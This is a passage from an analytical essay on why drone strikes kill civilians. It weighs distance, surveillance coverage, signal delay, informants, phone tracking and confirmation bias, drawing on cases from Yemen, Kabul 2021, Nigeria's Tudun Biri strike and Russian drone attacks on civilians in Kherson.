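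Most of the aircraft flew from Djibouti, which lies between Yemen and Somalia. In Iraq, more than 80 per cent of the command's operations to kill or capture someone had taken place within 150 kilometres of an air base. Most targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometres from Djibouti, and those in Somalia could be more than 1,000. At an illustrative speed of 200 kilometres an hour, flying 500 kilometres takes two and a half hours and flying 1,000 takes five. The task force found that aircraft could spend half their air time in transit, which matches the table's figure for a drone with 20 hours of flight time and a target 1,000 kilometres away. A drone sent to Yemen should have spent a smaller share of its time in transit, but crewed spy planes, which could not stay over a target for as long, still made most of the flights there in June 2012.

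The command measured its coverage in "orbits", each an unbroken watch over one target. Three orbits over Yemen took an average of 15 flights a day, or five per orbit. If only one aircraft had watched each target at a time, each flight would have provided less than five hours of watching. Some aircraft flew together, so the real average was probably higher, but that was still little watching time for a flight from another country.

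The task force had too few aircraft to watch every suspect continuously, so it repeatedly lost sight of suspects. It called these gaps "blinks". Commanders also created gaps deliberately by gathering several aircraft over one target before a strike, which stopped surveillance of other targets. The command chronically missed its minimum number of orbits over Yemen. It did not reach the minimum over Somalia until the summer of 2012, when contractors began flying drones from Ethiopia and the military added unmanned helicopters. The number of Predators in Djibouti doubled during the study, but the task force still wanted more aircraft.

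That recommendation deserves some caution. According to The Intercept, the military was eager at the time to make the case for more bases, more drones and better sensors, because the White House was considering moving most of the CIA's drone programme to the Pentagon. Engadget's *America's drone strike program needs a low-tech fix* also quotes the philosopher Ryan Jenkins, who accepts that a larger fleet could close the gaps in coverage but points out that it would not show whether the person holding a phone is the person the analysts think he is.

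The task force described weaknesses in the intelligence that had little to do with flight time. More than half of the information on targets in Yemen and Somalia was signals intelligence, often from foreign partners, and most of the rest was human-source intelligence from the CIA. Analysts received 50 reports of mobile phone data a month from Yemen and 160 from Somalia, compared with 8,900 from Afghanistan, where the United States had tens of thousands of troops. They relied on these signals to find a suspect, then studied video for physical features to confirm his identity, but only some of the Reapers had high-definition cameras.

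The shortage of ground forces also limited what analysts could learn after a strike. In Iraq and Afghanistan, special forces often raided a house, seized papers and phones, questioned the survivors and used what they learned to find the next target. In Yemen and Somalia, 75 per cent of operations were strikes, and usually nobody was on the ground to collect anything. The drone stayed overhead to record video and check whether the target's phone had gone dead. A dead phone shows that the missile hit the phone or something near it, but not who was carrying it. Each strike therefore left analysts with less information for the next case than a capture would have, and with little chance of discovering a mistake.

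The task force recommended more captures by local forces, helped by small teams of American advisers. But relying on local governments has its own dangers. In 2011 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials had not told them he was at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. "We think we got played," one said. The Yemeni government disputed the account.

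The study links distance much more firmly to poor coverage and intelligence than to civilian deaths. It was meant to explain why the command had struck so few of the people on its list, and The Intercept notes that it hardly discussed the possibility of killing the wrong people. Thin coverage and unreliable signals probably cause misidentification, but the study did not count how often they did.

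A comparison of American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen offers some indirect evidence on whether the crew's distance affects civilian harm. *Improving Lethal Action* (Lewis, 2014) used open-source data to check whether American strikes were meeting the aims of the White House's 2013 guidance. The civilian casualty rate fell in Pakistan in both 2013 and 2014, but rose in Yemen in both years. Strikes in Yemen also became less successful against senior leaders from 2012 to 2014. American crews appear to have flown most missions over both countries from the United States, so their distance is a poor explanation for the difference. The weaker coverage and intelligence in Yemen are more plausible explanations. But the two campaigns also had different targets, and there were so few strikes a year that one or two with many civilian casualties could have produced the trend in Yemen.

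### Signal delay and the camera's view

The delay on a satellite link is partly due to distance. Communications satellites in geostationary orbit are about 36,000 kilometres up, so the picture takes about a quarter of a second to travel from the drone to the satellite and down to the ground. The crew's command takes another quarter of a second to go back. Compressing and relaying the video adds to this, and the total can exceed a second. The delay makes landing difficult, which helps to explain why a team at the forward airfield lands the aircraft.

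During a strike, the satellite delay matters less than the missile's flight time. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in a one-second delay, but about 280 metres if the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive. A pilot on board an aircraft who fired from the same range would face the same 20 seconds. The satellite delay leaves a crew about a second less to steer the missile away from a child who runs into view, which could cost a life in a particular case. But it cannot explain why a crew mistakes civilians for fighters over a period of hours, as happened in Kabul in 2021.

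The camera's narrow view is a more plausible cause of harm. From 8 kilometres away, a one-degree field of view covers an area about 140 metres across. A car 250 metres from the target is outside the picture when the crew fires, but at 50 kilometres an hour it can reach the target before the missile does. The crew can zoom out, but it loses detail. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 11 centimetres with the one-degree field. With a ten-degree field, the picture covers 1.4 kilometres and each pixel more than a metre, so a person is little more than a speck. The narrow view may be why some crews in Lewis and Vavrichek's Afghan cases lost sight of the area around the target.

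This problem comes from looking through a lens from several kilometres up, and pilots in the air have it too. *Not so remote drone warfare* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021), which draws on interviews with French Reaper crews, notes that jet pilots also follow people through a camera, on smaller, lower-definition screens and for much less time. A second drone could watch the surroundings while the first stays on the target, but in Djibouti that would have meant taking it away from another suspect.

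### Over-the-horizon strikes after Afghanistan

The United States withdrew its last troops from Afghanistan at the end of August 2021. President Biden's administration said it would keep acting against terrorists there from "over the horizon", meaning with drones and other aircraft from bases outside the country. The United States had no base in any country bordering Afghanistan, so its drones had to fly from the Persian Gulf around Iran. If that flight took seven hours each way, a drone that could stay airborne for 20 hours would have six hours over Afghanistan, and watching one house constantly would take four drones.

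*Counterterrorism from the Sky?*, a 2022 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the longer flight as a smaller problem than the loss of information from the ground. Governments turn to drones because they have no forces on the ground, the report argues, but those forces used to supply much of the information that drone strikes need. Without informants or patrols to check against, officials may rely on blurry or outdated images and see in them what they already expect. The report also warns of incomplete pattern-of-life analysis and of decisions made under time pressure. It accepts continued drone strikes but recommends targeting networks of known people and avoiding signature strikes.

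Supporters of the policy can point to the American drone strike that killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, on the balcony of a house in Kabul in July 2022, eleven months after the withdrawal. American officials reported no civilian casualties and said that intelligence agencies had studied the house and its residents for months. So the distance to the nearest base did not prevent a discriminating strike when the agencies had time and good sources. But al-Zawahiri was one of the most wanted men in the world, and few other suspects would attract so much effort.

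It is also hard to find out whom a strike killed without access to the ground. CSIS cites a New York Times investigation of 103 coalition air strikes around the Iraqi town of Qayara during the war against Islamic State. One in five had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate. About half of the strikes that killed civilians had no discernible Islamic State target nearby. The reporters learned this by visiting the sites and talking to residents. Most of the coalition's bombs came from crewed aircraft, and Iraqi forces were fighting on the ground, so neither pilots in the air nor allied troops in the region were enough to prevent the errors or record them.

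### French crews in the Sahel

France offers a way to look at the crew's distance separately. Its air force successfully tested satellite control from home in 2014 but continued to send its drone crews to the theatre of war. They worked from Bagram in Afghanistan between 2009 and 2012, and from 2013 at an air base in Niamey, Niger. France began armed drone strikes in December 2019. Jeangène Vilmer explains the choice to send crews abroad partly by a military culture that values contact with the enemy and partly by the strain that American crews suffered when they fought from home.

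Drone crews interviewed in 2020 thought being based in the region helped them interpret what they saw. They could rarely leave the base, but they learned about marriage, children and cooking by talking with local people, so they could recognise ordinary behaviour on the screen. Special forces came to the cockpit to discuss missions in person, and fighter pilots looked at the drone's picture before taking off.

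The French also put more people in the same room. A pilot and a sensor operator sit in front, with an intelligence officer and an image analyst behind them. In the American system those four may work in three different places, sometimes on different continents. French officers believed that separating them would "generate a lot of errors", because people attend only to their own part of the job. They encouraged everyone in the room to voice disagreement.

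This arrangement addresses the poor exchange of information that Larry Lewis blamed for the high rate of civilian harm from drones in Afghanistan. Long flights from base and a lack of friendly troops on the ground are unlikely to explain that rate, because most bases there were close to the fighting and friendly troops were all over the country. The crew's distance may therefore matter mainly because it separates people who need to talk to each other. If so, a well-organised team in one building in Nevada might do better than a badly organised one near the front.

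The French account rests on interviews with crews who were proud of their model, and it gives no figures for civilian harm. A strike in central Mali also gives reason to doubt that the model prevented mistakes. On 3 January 2021, French jets bombed a gathering near the village of Bounti after a Reaper had observed it. UN investigators in Mali concluded that it was a wedding celebration with a few armed men present, and that 19 of the 22 dead were civilians. The French government rejected this and maintained that the strike had killed only fighters. If the UN was right, a crew stationed in the region had helped to identify a wedding party as a military target. Niamey is hundreds of kilometres from Bounti, and living there does not by itself make a crew familiar with a village in another country.

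U.S. drone operations could have provided a better test. According to Jeangène Vilmer, the Army operated its Gray Eagle drones from inside Iraq, while the Air Force flew most of its Reaper missions from the United States. Comparing civilian casualty incidents per engagement, for similar missions in the same war, would come close to isolating the effect of the crew's location. The U.S. military does not appear to have published such a comparison.

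### The strike on Tudun Biri

On the night of 3 December 2023, a Nigerian army drone attacked villagers in Tudun Biri, in the north-western state of Kaduna, who had gathered to celebrate the birthday of the Prophet Muhammad. Nigeria's emergency agency reported 85 burials, and Amnesty International put the death toll at about 120. Survivors said a second explosion hit people who had come to help the wounded. The army admitted the mistake, and its spokesman said troops on an aerial patrol had misread the villagers' behaviour as that of bandits, the armed gangs that raid and kidnap in the region.

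The army misidentified the gathering from a pattern of behaviour, much like the errors in American signature strikes, but it did so in its own country. It has a divisional headquarters in the city of Kaduna, in the same part of the state as the village. Wherever the crew sat, officers were close enough that they could probably have found someone who knew what the gathering was, perhaps by phoning a village leader, but being close did not ensure that anyone checked.

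One strike shows that crews near the victims can make such mistakes, but not how often they do.

### Short-range drones in Ukraine

Most drones used in war have never needed a satellite link. A short-range drone in Ukraine is typically a small aircraft that drops a grenade or crashes into its target and explodes. Its operator watches its camera feed, often from only a few kilometres away. Small battery-powered models usually fly for less than an hour, so a nearby operator may have much less time to study a person than a Reaper crew on the other side of the world.

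These drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN figures in Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory caused 89 per cent of the casualties, and the rest occurred in Russian-occupied territory. The toll has risen sharply since. The table combines September's figures from UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026) with October's from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). All these figures are UN counts of confirmed cases.

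| Civilian casualties in Ukraine, 2026 | September: killed / injured | October: killed / injured |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones | 87 / 475 | 68 / 380 |
| Long-range missiles and drones | 165 / 1,119 | 177 / 1,108 |
| All weapons | 328 / 2,105 | 372 / 1,981 |

In these two months, short-range drones killed 155 civilians, more than a third as many as in the first 38 months of the war. UN News (2026) reports that their growing use has also impeded evacuations from areas near the front. Both armies now use far more of these drones and nobody publishes a reliable count of flights, so the rise in deaths does not show that each flight has become more dangerous to civilians. The larger totals for long-range weapons do not show that distance makes attackers less careful, because a long-range missile carries a much bigger warhead and Russia often fires such weapons at cities.

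An attacker's intention matters more here than any of these differences. Residents around Kherson, a city on the Dnipro river in southern Ukraine, had complained for months that drones were chasing them. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, concluded in its May 2025 report *They are hunting us* that Russian forces had attacked civilians there on purpose, mainly to spread terror. It classed the attacks as war crimes and as the crime against humanity of murder.

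Brovko and Kovalenko, in *UN*, a summary for the Ukrainian news site Babel, report that UN investigators interviewed more than 90 residents and geolocated more than 120 videos. The drone attacks began in July 2024 and affected Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the river bank. By official figures, they had killed almost 150 civilians. Operators on the opposite bank hit people on foot and in vehicles, as well as ambulances. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Комісія ООН*, a Ukrainian-language account of the report, the operators used live video to aim at people who were evidently civilians. In one case a drone wounded a man on a moped, and two more explosives fell on an ambulance while its crew was treating him.

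By October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) had traced the attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river, in three regions, and described a coordinated effort to drive civilians from their homes. Much of the evidence of intent came from hundreds of drone-camera videos published by Russian Telegram channels linked to the attacking units. NDTV's *Crimes Against Humanity* quotes the commission's conclusion that the footage "leaves no doubt that they intended to target civilians".

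The commission had better access to the Ukrainian side. Russia does not recognise the commission and did not answer its questions, so the commission could not corroborate allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province. Elsewhere in its work, it did find Ukrainian authorities responsible for some violations, including indiscriminate attacks (Interfax-Ukraine, *UN Commission confirms findings of its investigation following visit to Ukraine*, 2025). The total harm on the Russian-held side remains uncertain, but this does not weaken the video evidence from Kherson.

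The Kherson attacks differ from the strikes at Tudun Biri and Kabul, where people fired because they believed something false about the victims and better information might have stopped them. The operators at Kherson were close, had a clear live picture, and attacked people they could see were civilians. A better camera or a shorter distance would only have made them more effective. Counting these deaths as "drone errors" leads to the wrong conclusion about how to prevent both deliberate attacks and mistakes. Some of the other short-range casualties in Ukraine may well be mistakes, but the monthly UN figures do not separate them from deliberate attacks.

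Casualties in Kherson region fell in October 2026, to 6 killed and 105 injured by all weapons. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine suggests that a temporary local ceasefire may have contributed. While it lasted, the mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, only from mines. The operators had briefly stopped attacking, though they were no more distant from the people across the river than before.

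### Friendly troops and urgent requests for fire

Long flights and the absence of people on the ground explain mistaken strikes more convincingly than the crew's distance does, and signal delay is the least convincing explanation. But this judgement rests on comparisons between campaigns and on single incidents. No public data record the distance to the airfield, the crew's location, the presence of ground forces and who died for each strike. The effect of ground forces also varies, since friendly troops can make a mistaken strike more or less likely.

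Soldiers who know an area can stop a car, speak to its driver and return to a site the next morning. They can also come under attack and call for help. A French crew member told Jeangène Vilmer that hearing the troops on the radio made him feel as if he were on the ground with them. An American officer described hearing gunfire and a voice calling for help, and trying everything he could to get that person out of trouble. This attachment protects soldiers, but it can also make a crew quicker to decide that an ambiguous figure is an attacker.

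Even a calm officer has reason to accept weaker evidence when his own troops are in danger. Suppose he considers killing a group of civilians five times as bad as letting fighters escape. He should fire only if he is more than 83 per cent sure that the people are fighters, since 5 ÷ (5 + 1) is about 0.83. If the same people may be about to attack his soldiers, and he thinks failing to stop them would be as bad as killing the civilians, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The law tells him to presume that anyone whose status is in doubt is a civilian, and does not let him decide by such a formula. But it allows him to protect his troops, and he may have only minutes to decide.

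The Farah bombing of 2009 took place during a ground battle, and in Kabul in 2021 the crews were trying to protect the troops at the airport from another attack. In the Uruzgan attack of 2010, which Lewis also examines, the Predator crew was watching over an American team on the ground and looking for threats to it. The team was several kilometres from the civilians' vehicles and could not see who was in them, so it depended on the crew's description.

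## Human sources, phone signals and video as evidence

Before a strike, somebody has to establish who a person is, whether he is at the place the missile will hit, and who else is there. Video, phone signals and informants each help with part of this, and analysts make mistakes when they rely on one of them for something it cannot establish.

### What each source can establish

Video shows what people do but usually not why, so analysts have to infer the reason. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, analysed more than 1,300 of the American military's own assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Khan, a New York Times reporter, had obtained them through a lawsuit. Crewed aircraft dropped most of the bombs in that campaign, but the people choosing targets relied on the same kind of overhead video that a drone crew uses.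 In November 2016, a special operations task force looking for a bomb factory north of Raqqa, Syria, saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of home-made explosives. It hit a truck that had left the compound, saw what looked like a second explosion on the same video, took this as proof that the truck was carrying explosives, and got approval to strike three buildings. A later military review found no ammonium nitrate and no second explosion. The blast had only looked bigger because the truck was close to a building, and the compound was probably a cotton gin.

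In Mosul the year before, staff had decided that a house was an Islamic State coordination centre, partly because up to seven men stood outside and some of them opened the gate for cars. Nobody saw any weapons. The military's review did not find this unusual, since Islamic State fighters tended to hide theirs. That may be true, but the absence of visible weapons was still not evidence that the men were fighters. The strike killed four civilians. The review acknowledged that more video might have shown women and domestic activity.

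A phone signal can locate a device at night or under a roof, where a camera is little help, but it doesn't reveal people nearby who have no phone or have switched theirs off.

A human source may know who else is in the house, and that knowledge might have prevented some of the worst incidents in Khan's files. In June 2015 the coalition bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The planners expected no civilian deaths and listed a shed as the nearest building of concern. They did not know that displaced families who could not afford rent were living around the industrial district, though almost any resident could have told them. As many as 70 civilians died. In west Mosul in March 2017, an American aircraft attacked two snipers in a building where explosives were stored. The explosives went off and killed at least 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors.

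### Combining the evidence

Bayes's rule is a formula for how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and should change nothing.

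Suppose analysts know that a militant commander is one of 20 men who use a certain guesthouse. (All the numbers here are invented.) Before any other evidence, each man has a 5 per cent chance of being the commander, or odds of 1 to 19. A drone crew then sees one of the men change cars on his way home. The commander would do this on half of his journeys and the other men on a tenth of theirs, so the sighting is five times as likely if this man is the commander as if he is not. Next, analysts trace a phone they believe is the commander's to the man's location, which is ten times as likely if he is the commander. Finally, an informant who has never heard of the phone names the same man, which is also ten times as likely if he is the commander.

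| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Suspicious behaviour | 5 | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| Phone match | 10 | 50 to 19 | 72% |
| Independent informant | 10 | 500 to 19 | 96% |

The man is still probably innocent, even after behaving suspiciously. The commander is much more likely to behave this way than any one of the other men, but there are 19 of them. Signature strikes have this weakness because they rest mainly on behaviour.

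The step from 72 to 96 per cent depends on the informant being independent. Suppose analysts linked the phone to the commander only because a partner country's security service told them it was his, and the informant is repeating that service's story. He would say the same thing whether or not the story was true, so his report multiplies the odds by about 1 and the probability stays near 72 per cent. An officer who sees video, signals and a human source in the file may still feel 96 per cent sure. If he approved 100 strikes on evidence like this, about 28 would hit the wrong man, compared with about 4 if the informants were independent.

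The starting odds matter just as much. If the commander could be any of 1,000 men in a town, the same three pieces of independent evidence would raise the probability to only 33 per cent.

Nobody has reliable figures like these for real informants or real phone matches, and an officer who put guesses into the formula could easily become overconfident. The calculation is more useful for working out what to ask, such as how many people who are not fighters behave like this, and whether two of the reports could have come from the same person.

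### How human sources fail

An informant with a grudge will name his rival whether or not the rival is a militant, so his report has a ratio close to 1 however detailed it sounds. Payment causes a milder version of the problem. If an informant who is paid for each name would name an innocent man half as readily as the commander, his ratio is 2 instead of 10, and the probability in the example rises from 72 to only 84 per cent. An officer can test a source by checking his earlier reports and asking how he knows what he reports, but this takes time and usually requires somebody who can meet him.

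Partner governments have interests too. International Crisis Group's *Drones* (2013) describes a Pakistani military that condemned American strikes in public but wanted more control over the choice of targets. It often wanted to punish its own enemies and sometimes, allegedly, to protect militants it was on good terms with, such as the leaders of the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group. Its support for the strikes declined in 2010, when the United States began to target those allies as well as al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. By 2013 the American target list reportedly included Mullah Fazlullah, who attacked Pakistani soldiers and civilians from across the Afghan border. International Crisis Group thought his inclusion reflected Pakistan's priorities more than America's. Such a partner can mislead by reporting accurately on its enemies and leaving out its friends. It can also fail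 to mention that an official is meeting with militants, as American officers suspected had happened after they killed a local governor in Yemen.

A partner's mistaken assurance contributed to American strikes at Baghuz, in Syria, on 18 March 2019. The Syrian Democratic Forces, the Kurdish-led militia that fought Islamic State on the ground, came under attack and asked for American air support. Hathaway and Khan recount that the American ground commander authorised the strikes after receiving confirmation that there were no civilians in the area. An analyst who was watching wrote on a secure chat system, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, later said the strikes had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not classify another 60 of the dead as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes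 took up arms.

The commander had more than the militia's word. American special forces on the ground could not see any civilians, and neither could the people watching a drone's video. All three sources were wrong. Reports of seeing nobody are weak evidence when people are hiding from bombs. Suppose each source would miss sheltering families four times out of five. A report of "no civilians" is then only 1.25 times as likely when the area is empty as when families are there. Three independent reports would roughly double the odds that the area was empty, raising an even chance to about 66 per cent. Militiamen under fire also had an obvious reason to want the bombs quickly, although this does not show that they lied.

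Even an honest and accurate report goes out of date. In March 2017 American planners approved four targets in Tabqa, another Syrian town, as the same militia prepared to enter it. They identified one building as an Islamic State headquarters from a single report, dated the previous October, that the group's security chief had frequented it. The target file included warnings that there was no video of the target and that some of the intelligence was insufficient, but staff took the building off the no-strike list on the grounds that only Islamic State used it. They had about a minute of footage of the building from before and after the attack. The evidence that a second building was a headquarters was similarly thin. The military concluded that ten civilians had died in the strikes.

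The planners' intelligence on a third target, a "weapons factory", was 10 and 28 months old and described a building that had once been a bakery. After the strike, photographs and videos of casualties from a bakery in the town appeared online, but the coalition rejected the claim for lack of evidence. Hathaway and Khan do not say whether the October report on the headquarters came from an informant. Its age would have been a problem in either case, because a man's habits in October are poor evidence of who is in a building in March.

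### Phones and the people who carry them

Analysts who target a phone can link it to the wrong person at the start or fail to notice when it changes hands. A man may lend his phone to his brother, sell it, or swap SIM cards with friends because he knows someone is tracking him. The first mistake is more dangerous because once analysts believe a number belongs to a commander, they will read each call to a known militant as further proof, even though the real owner may have ordinary reasons to know militants.

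This seems to have happened in Takhar province, in northern Afghanistan, in September 2010. American aircraft attacked an election convoy and killed ten people. The military said that it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor for the province. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, investigated and concluded that the man identified as Amin was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had been living openly in Kabul and was campaigning for a parliamentary candidate. The Americans had been tracking phones and came to believe that the two names belonged to one man. A researcher later found the real Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him. The military stood by its identification.

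As a former Taliban commander, Amanullah would naturally have old comrades' numbers in his phone, so his calls were weak evidence that he was still fighting. Many people in Kabul knew him and could have said who he was. The tracking may have followed the phone perfectly, but it still led the aircraft to the wrong man.

Analysts can check a match by comparing the voice on a call with a recording, or a drone crew can watch whether the man puts a phone to his ear when the call begins. These checks help to show that this man is holding this phone, but somebody still has to establish independently whose phone it is. Usually a human source does that. The United States had few human sources in Yemen and Somalia, so it had to rely more on phone signals there.

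### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine others in Kabul involved all these kinds of evidence, and its public record is unusually full. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, gave a timed account of the strike at a press briefing on 17 September, and U.S. Central Command (2021) published the transcript.

In the 36 hours before the strike, which came days after the suicide bombing at the airport, commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats, some of which conflicted. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Separate intelligence pointed to a compound where planners from the Afghan branch of Islamic State were said to be working, and as many as six Reaper drones were monitoring it that morning. A white Corolla drove in at 8:52, and the drones followed it for the rest of the day.

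| Time | What the cameras showed | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 9:35 | Three men enter a second compound | An office of Ahmadi's employer, the aid group Nutrition and Education International |
| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs from the car | A stop at the same office |
| 2:00–3:47 | Men load supposed explosives into the boot | Probably water canisters |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport | Ahmadi's family home |
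| 4:53 | The missile hits, followed by a large fireball | Most likely gas from a propane tank |

The commanders did not know at the time that the second compound belonged to an aid organisation, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. At about the moment the men were unloading jugs there, American forces received a report that an Islamic State cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The report could have been about a different car, since many people in a city of several million drop off supplies on any weekday morning, but it must have looked like independent confirmation.

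McKenzie did not say what kind of source had mentioned the Corolla, though people often call the report a tip, which suggests an informant. He said only that the threat reports were typically based on signals, with some from human sources, and that none came from the Taliban. The public evidence is therefore not enough to call the strike a failure of either human-source or signals intelligence. The report may even have been correct, if a bomber planned to use a white Corolla and the strike cell, the team directing the drones, followed a different one.

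The Corolla is one of the most common cars in Kabul, so the starting odds that any particular one carried a bomb were very low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the city had 5,000 white Corollas, that one of them carried a bomb, and that the bomber's car was 500 times as likely as any other to visit the suspected compound that morning. The visit would raise the odds from 1:4,999 to 500:4,999, a probability of about 9 per cent. That is easily enough to justify following the car. To raise the probability to 90 per cent, the rest of the day's evidence would have to be about 90 times as likely for a bomber as for an ordinary driver. The cameras showed a man collecting colleagues, calling at offices, carrying jugs and dropping his passengers off one by one. Very little of this was more likely for a bomber, and some of it was probably less likely.

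McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, because the cell had watched the car for eight hours and checked what it saw against all the available intelligence. He also said that his forces did not have "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Both statements can be true, because eight hours is long enough to see everywhere a car goes but not to learn who normally lives and works at each address. A local source can supply that information in one conversation. But the cell was in Qatar, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Americans at the airport could not send anyone out to ask.

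The cell may have been right to suspect the first compound, even though it was wrong about a visitor there. McKenzie said that militants fired rockets at the airport from the compound less than 24 hours later.

The crew set the missile to explode inside the car and waited for it to stop before firing, to reduce the danger to civilians. But the car stopped in a family courtyard, where Ahmadi's children were running out to greet him, The Intercept (2021) reports. The cell believed that only two men were there. An official investigation later found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time (CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*).

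The military first announced that it had stopped a car bomb, and officials said that large secondary explosions proved it. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called it a "righteous strike". Reporters who went to the house found that a large secondary explosion was implausible and that the driver was a long-serving aid worker. Gnych and Purkiss (2021), writing for Airwars, note that the military's admission on 17 September came after separate investigations by The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN. Central Command had acknowledged possible civilian casualties within hours and begun its own inquiry within a day, so it might have reached the same conclusion unaided. But The Intercept points out that Kabul was full of international media, which made the reporting easier. After a strike in a remote valley, the reported secondary explosions might have stayed on record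 as proof of a bomb.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led an independent review and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), confirmed that neither the car nor its driver had posed any threat. Said blamed "execution errors" together with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of law. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions, and a review of how strike teams check for civilians.

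The full report is secret, but The New York Times obtained the drone footage and published it in January 2022, as Khan explained in NPR's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022). A year later, after the newspaper sued, Central Command released 66 partly redacted pages of its own inquiry. Hathaway and Khan report that analysts had treated the "gingerly loading" of a package, a stop at a Taliban checkpoint and the closing of a gate behind the car as signs of an attack. Most drivers would have stopped at a checkpoint in a city the Taliban had just captured.

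Said believes the main error was in how people interpreted the evidence, and the released pages support him. But the evidence was also narrow, as Milburn had suspected, because almost everything the cell learned about Ahmadi came from watching his car.

### Civilian harm and the supply of tips

A strike that kills civilians may make residents less willing to talk, which would do further damage if human sources can prevent mistakes. Lewis lists this reluctance among the consequences of civilian casualties, alongside new recruits for terrorist groups and trouble with allies. This is plausible, but he does not measure the effect.

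In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro examined how the number of tips that residents gave to coalition forces during the Iraq war changed after either side killed civilians. They used declassified weekly counts of tips from each province. Tips fell after coalition forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did.

The study is fairly good evidence that residents punished the side that harmed them. Heavy fighting alone could produce a correlation between civilian deaths and fewer tips, because it kills civilians and also makes people afraid to be seen talking to soldiers. But that fear should reduce tips whichever side did the killing, and tips rose after insurgent killings.

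It is less clear how far the result applies to drone campaigns. In Iraq, residents could approach large numbers of American and Iraqi troops, and many of the civilian deaths in the study were unrelated to air strikes. Pakistan's tribal areas had no American patrols to talk to. International Crisis Group found people there reluctant to speak freely even to researchers, because they feared punishment by militants or another drone strike. Militants and Pakistani intelligence both put pressure on local journalists, one of whom said he could not write anything favourable about the strikes because "we don't want to end up dead". Where militants kill suspected informers, there may already be so few tips that a mistaken strike cannot reduce them much further. A strike could still leave the attackers without the few sources they have, which would matter more there than in Baghdad.

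The loss would affect later strikes. In the guesthouse example, analysts without an informant are left at 72 per cent. They can wait and risk letting a dangerous man escape, or fire and accept many more mistakes. If they kill the wrong man, the next informant is harder to find.

### Source quality and casualties

No public study appears to rate the human sources behind each strike and compare those ratings with the number of civilians killed. Armed forces closely guard informants' identities and black out much of the intelligence even in the files they release.

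The files Khan obtained are the nearest substitute, but they sort errors by what went wrong, not by the kind of source. The New York Times found that misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of the cases where the military accepted that civilians had probably died, but was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents at the sites its reporters visited. Failure to detect civilians was a factor in about a fifth of the military's cases and 37 per cent of those the reporters examined on the ground. A well-placed informant might have prevented many errors of both kinds, but the figures don't show how often the attackers had an informant or how often an informant misled them.

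Even complete files on these incidents would not be enough, because they cover only strikes that allegedly harmed civilians. Suppose 60 per cent of those strikes had relied on a single informant. That would be alarming if only 20 per cent of all strikes did, but reassuring if 80 per cent did. A proper study would also need to include strikes that harmed no civilians, and record for each strike how many independent sources supported it, how old their reports were, and how often those sources had been right before. Much of this should already be in the target files, but only the military and the intelligence agencies have access to them.

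## What crews and analysts do with the evidence

A commander on the ground who has to decide on a strike often relies on what other people tell him about the drone's video. The pilot talks to the ground force by radio. An American crew also has a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, who exchanges text messages with intelligence staff at other bases. Some of those staff are analysts trained to interpret the video, but the crew decides what to tell the ground force.

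HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes one team of analysts, in which a supervisor oversaw two "screeners", two video analysts and a geographical specialist. One video analyst watched the screen while the other typed their conclusions, and the screeners forwarded these to the coordinator in Nevada. The coordinator tells the pilot, who radios an air controller beside the ground commander. If the first analyst sees a child, the news may pass through five more people before the commander hears it. Any of them can correct a mistake, but they can also leave out a "possibly" or replace a description with a conclusion without the next person knowing. If "three men walking in a line" becomes "three fighters on patrol", the commander has less reason to ask what the men are doing.

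### The Uruzgan attack

Major General Timothy McHale's official investigation of the attack in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 runs to about 2,000 pages, including 57 interviews and a 76-page transcript of what the drone crew said to each other and over the radio. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) describes the file as the only public record of an armed drone crew's activities during a live operation.

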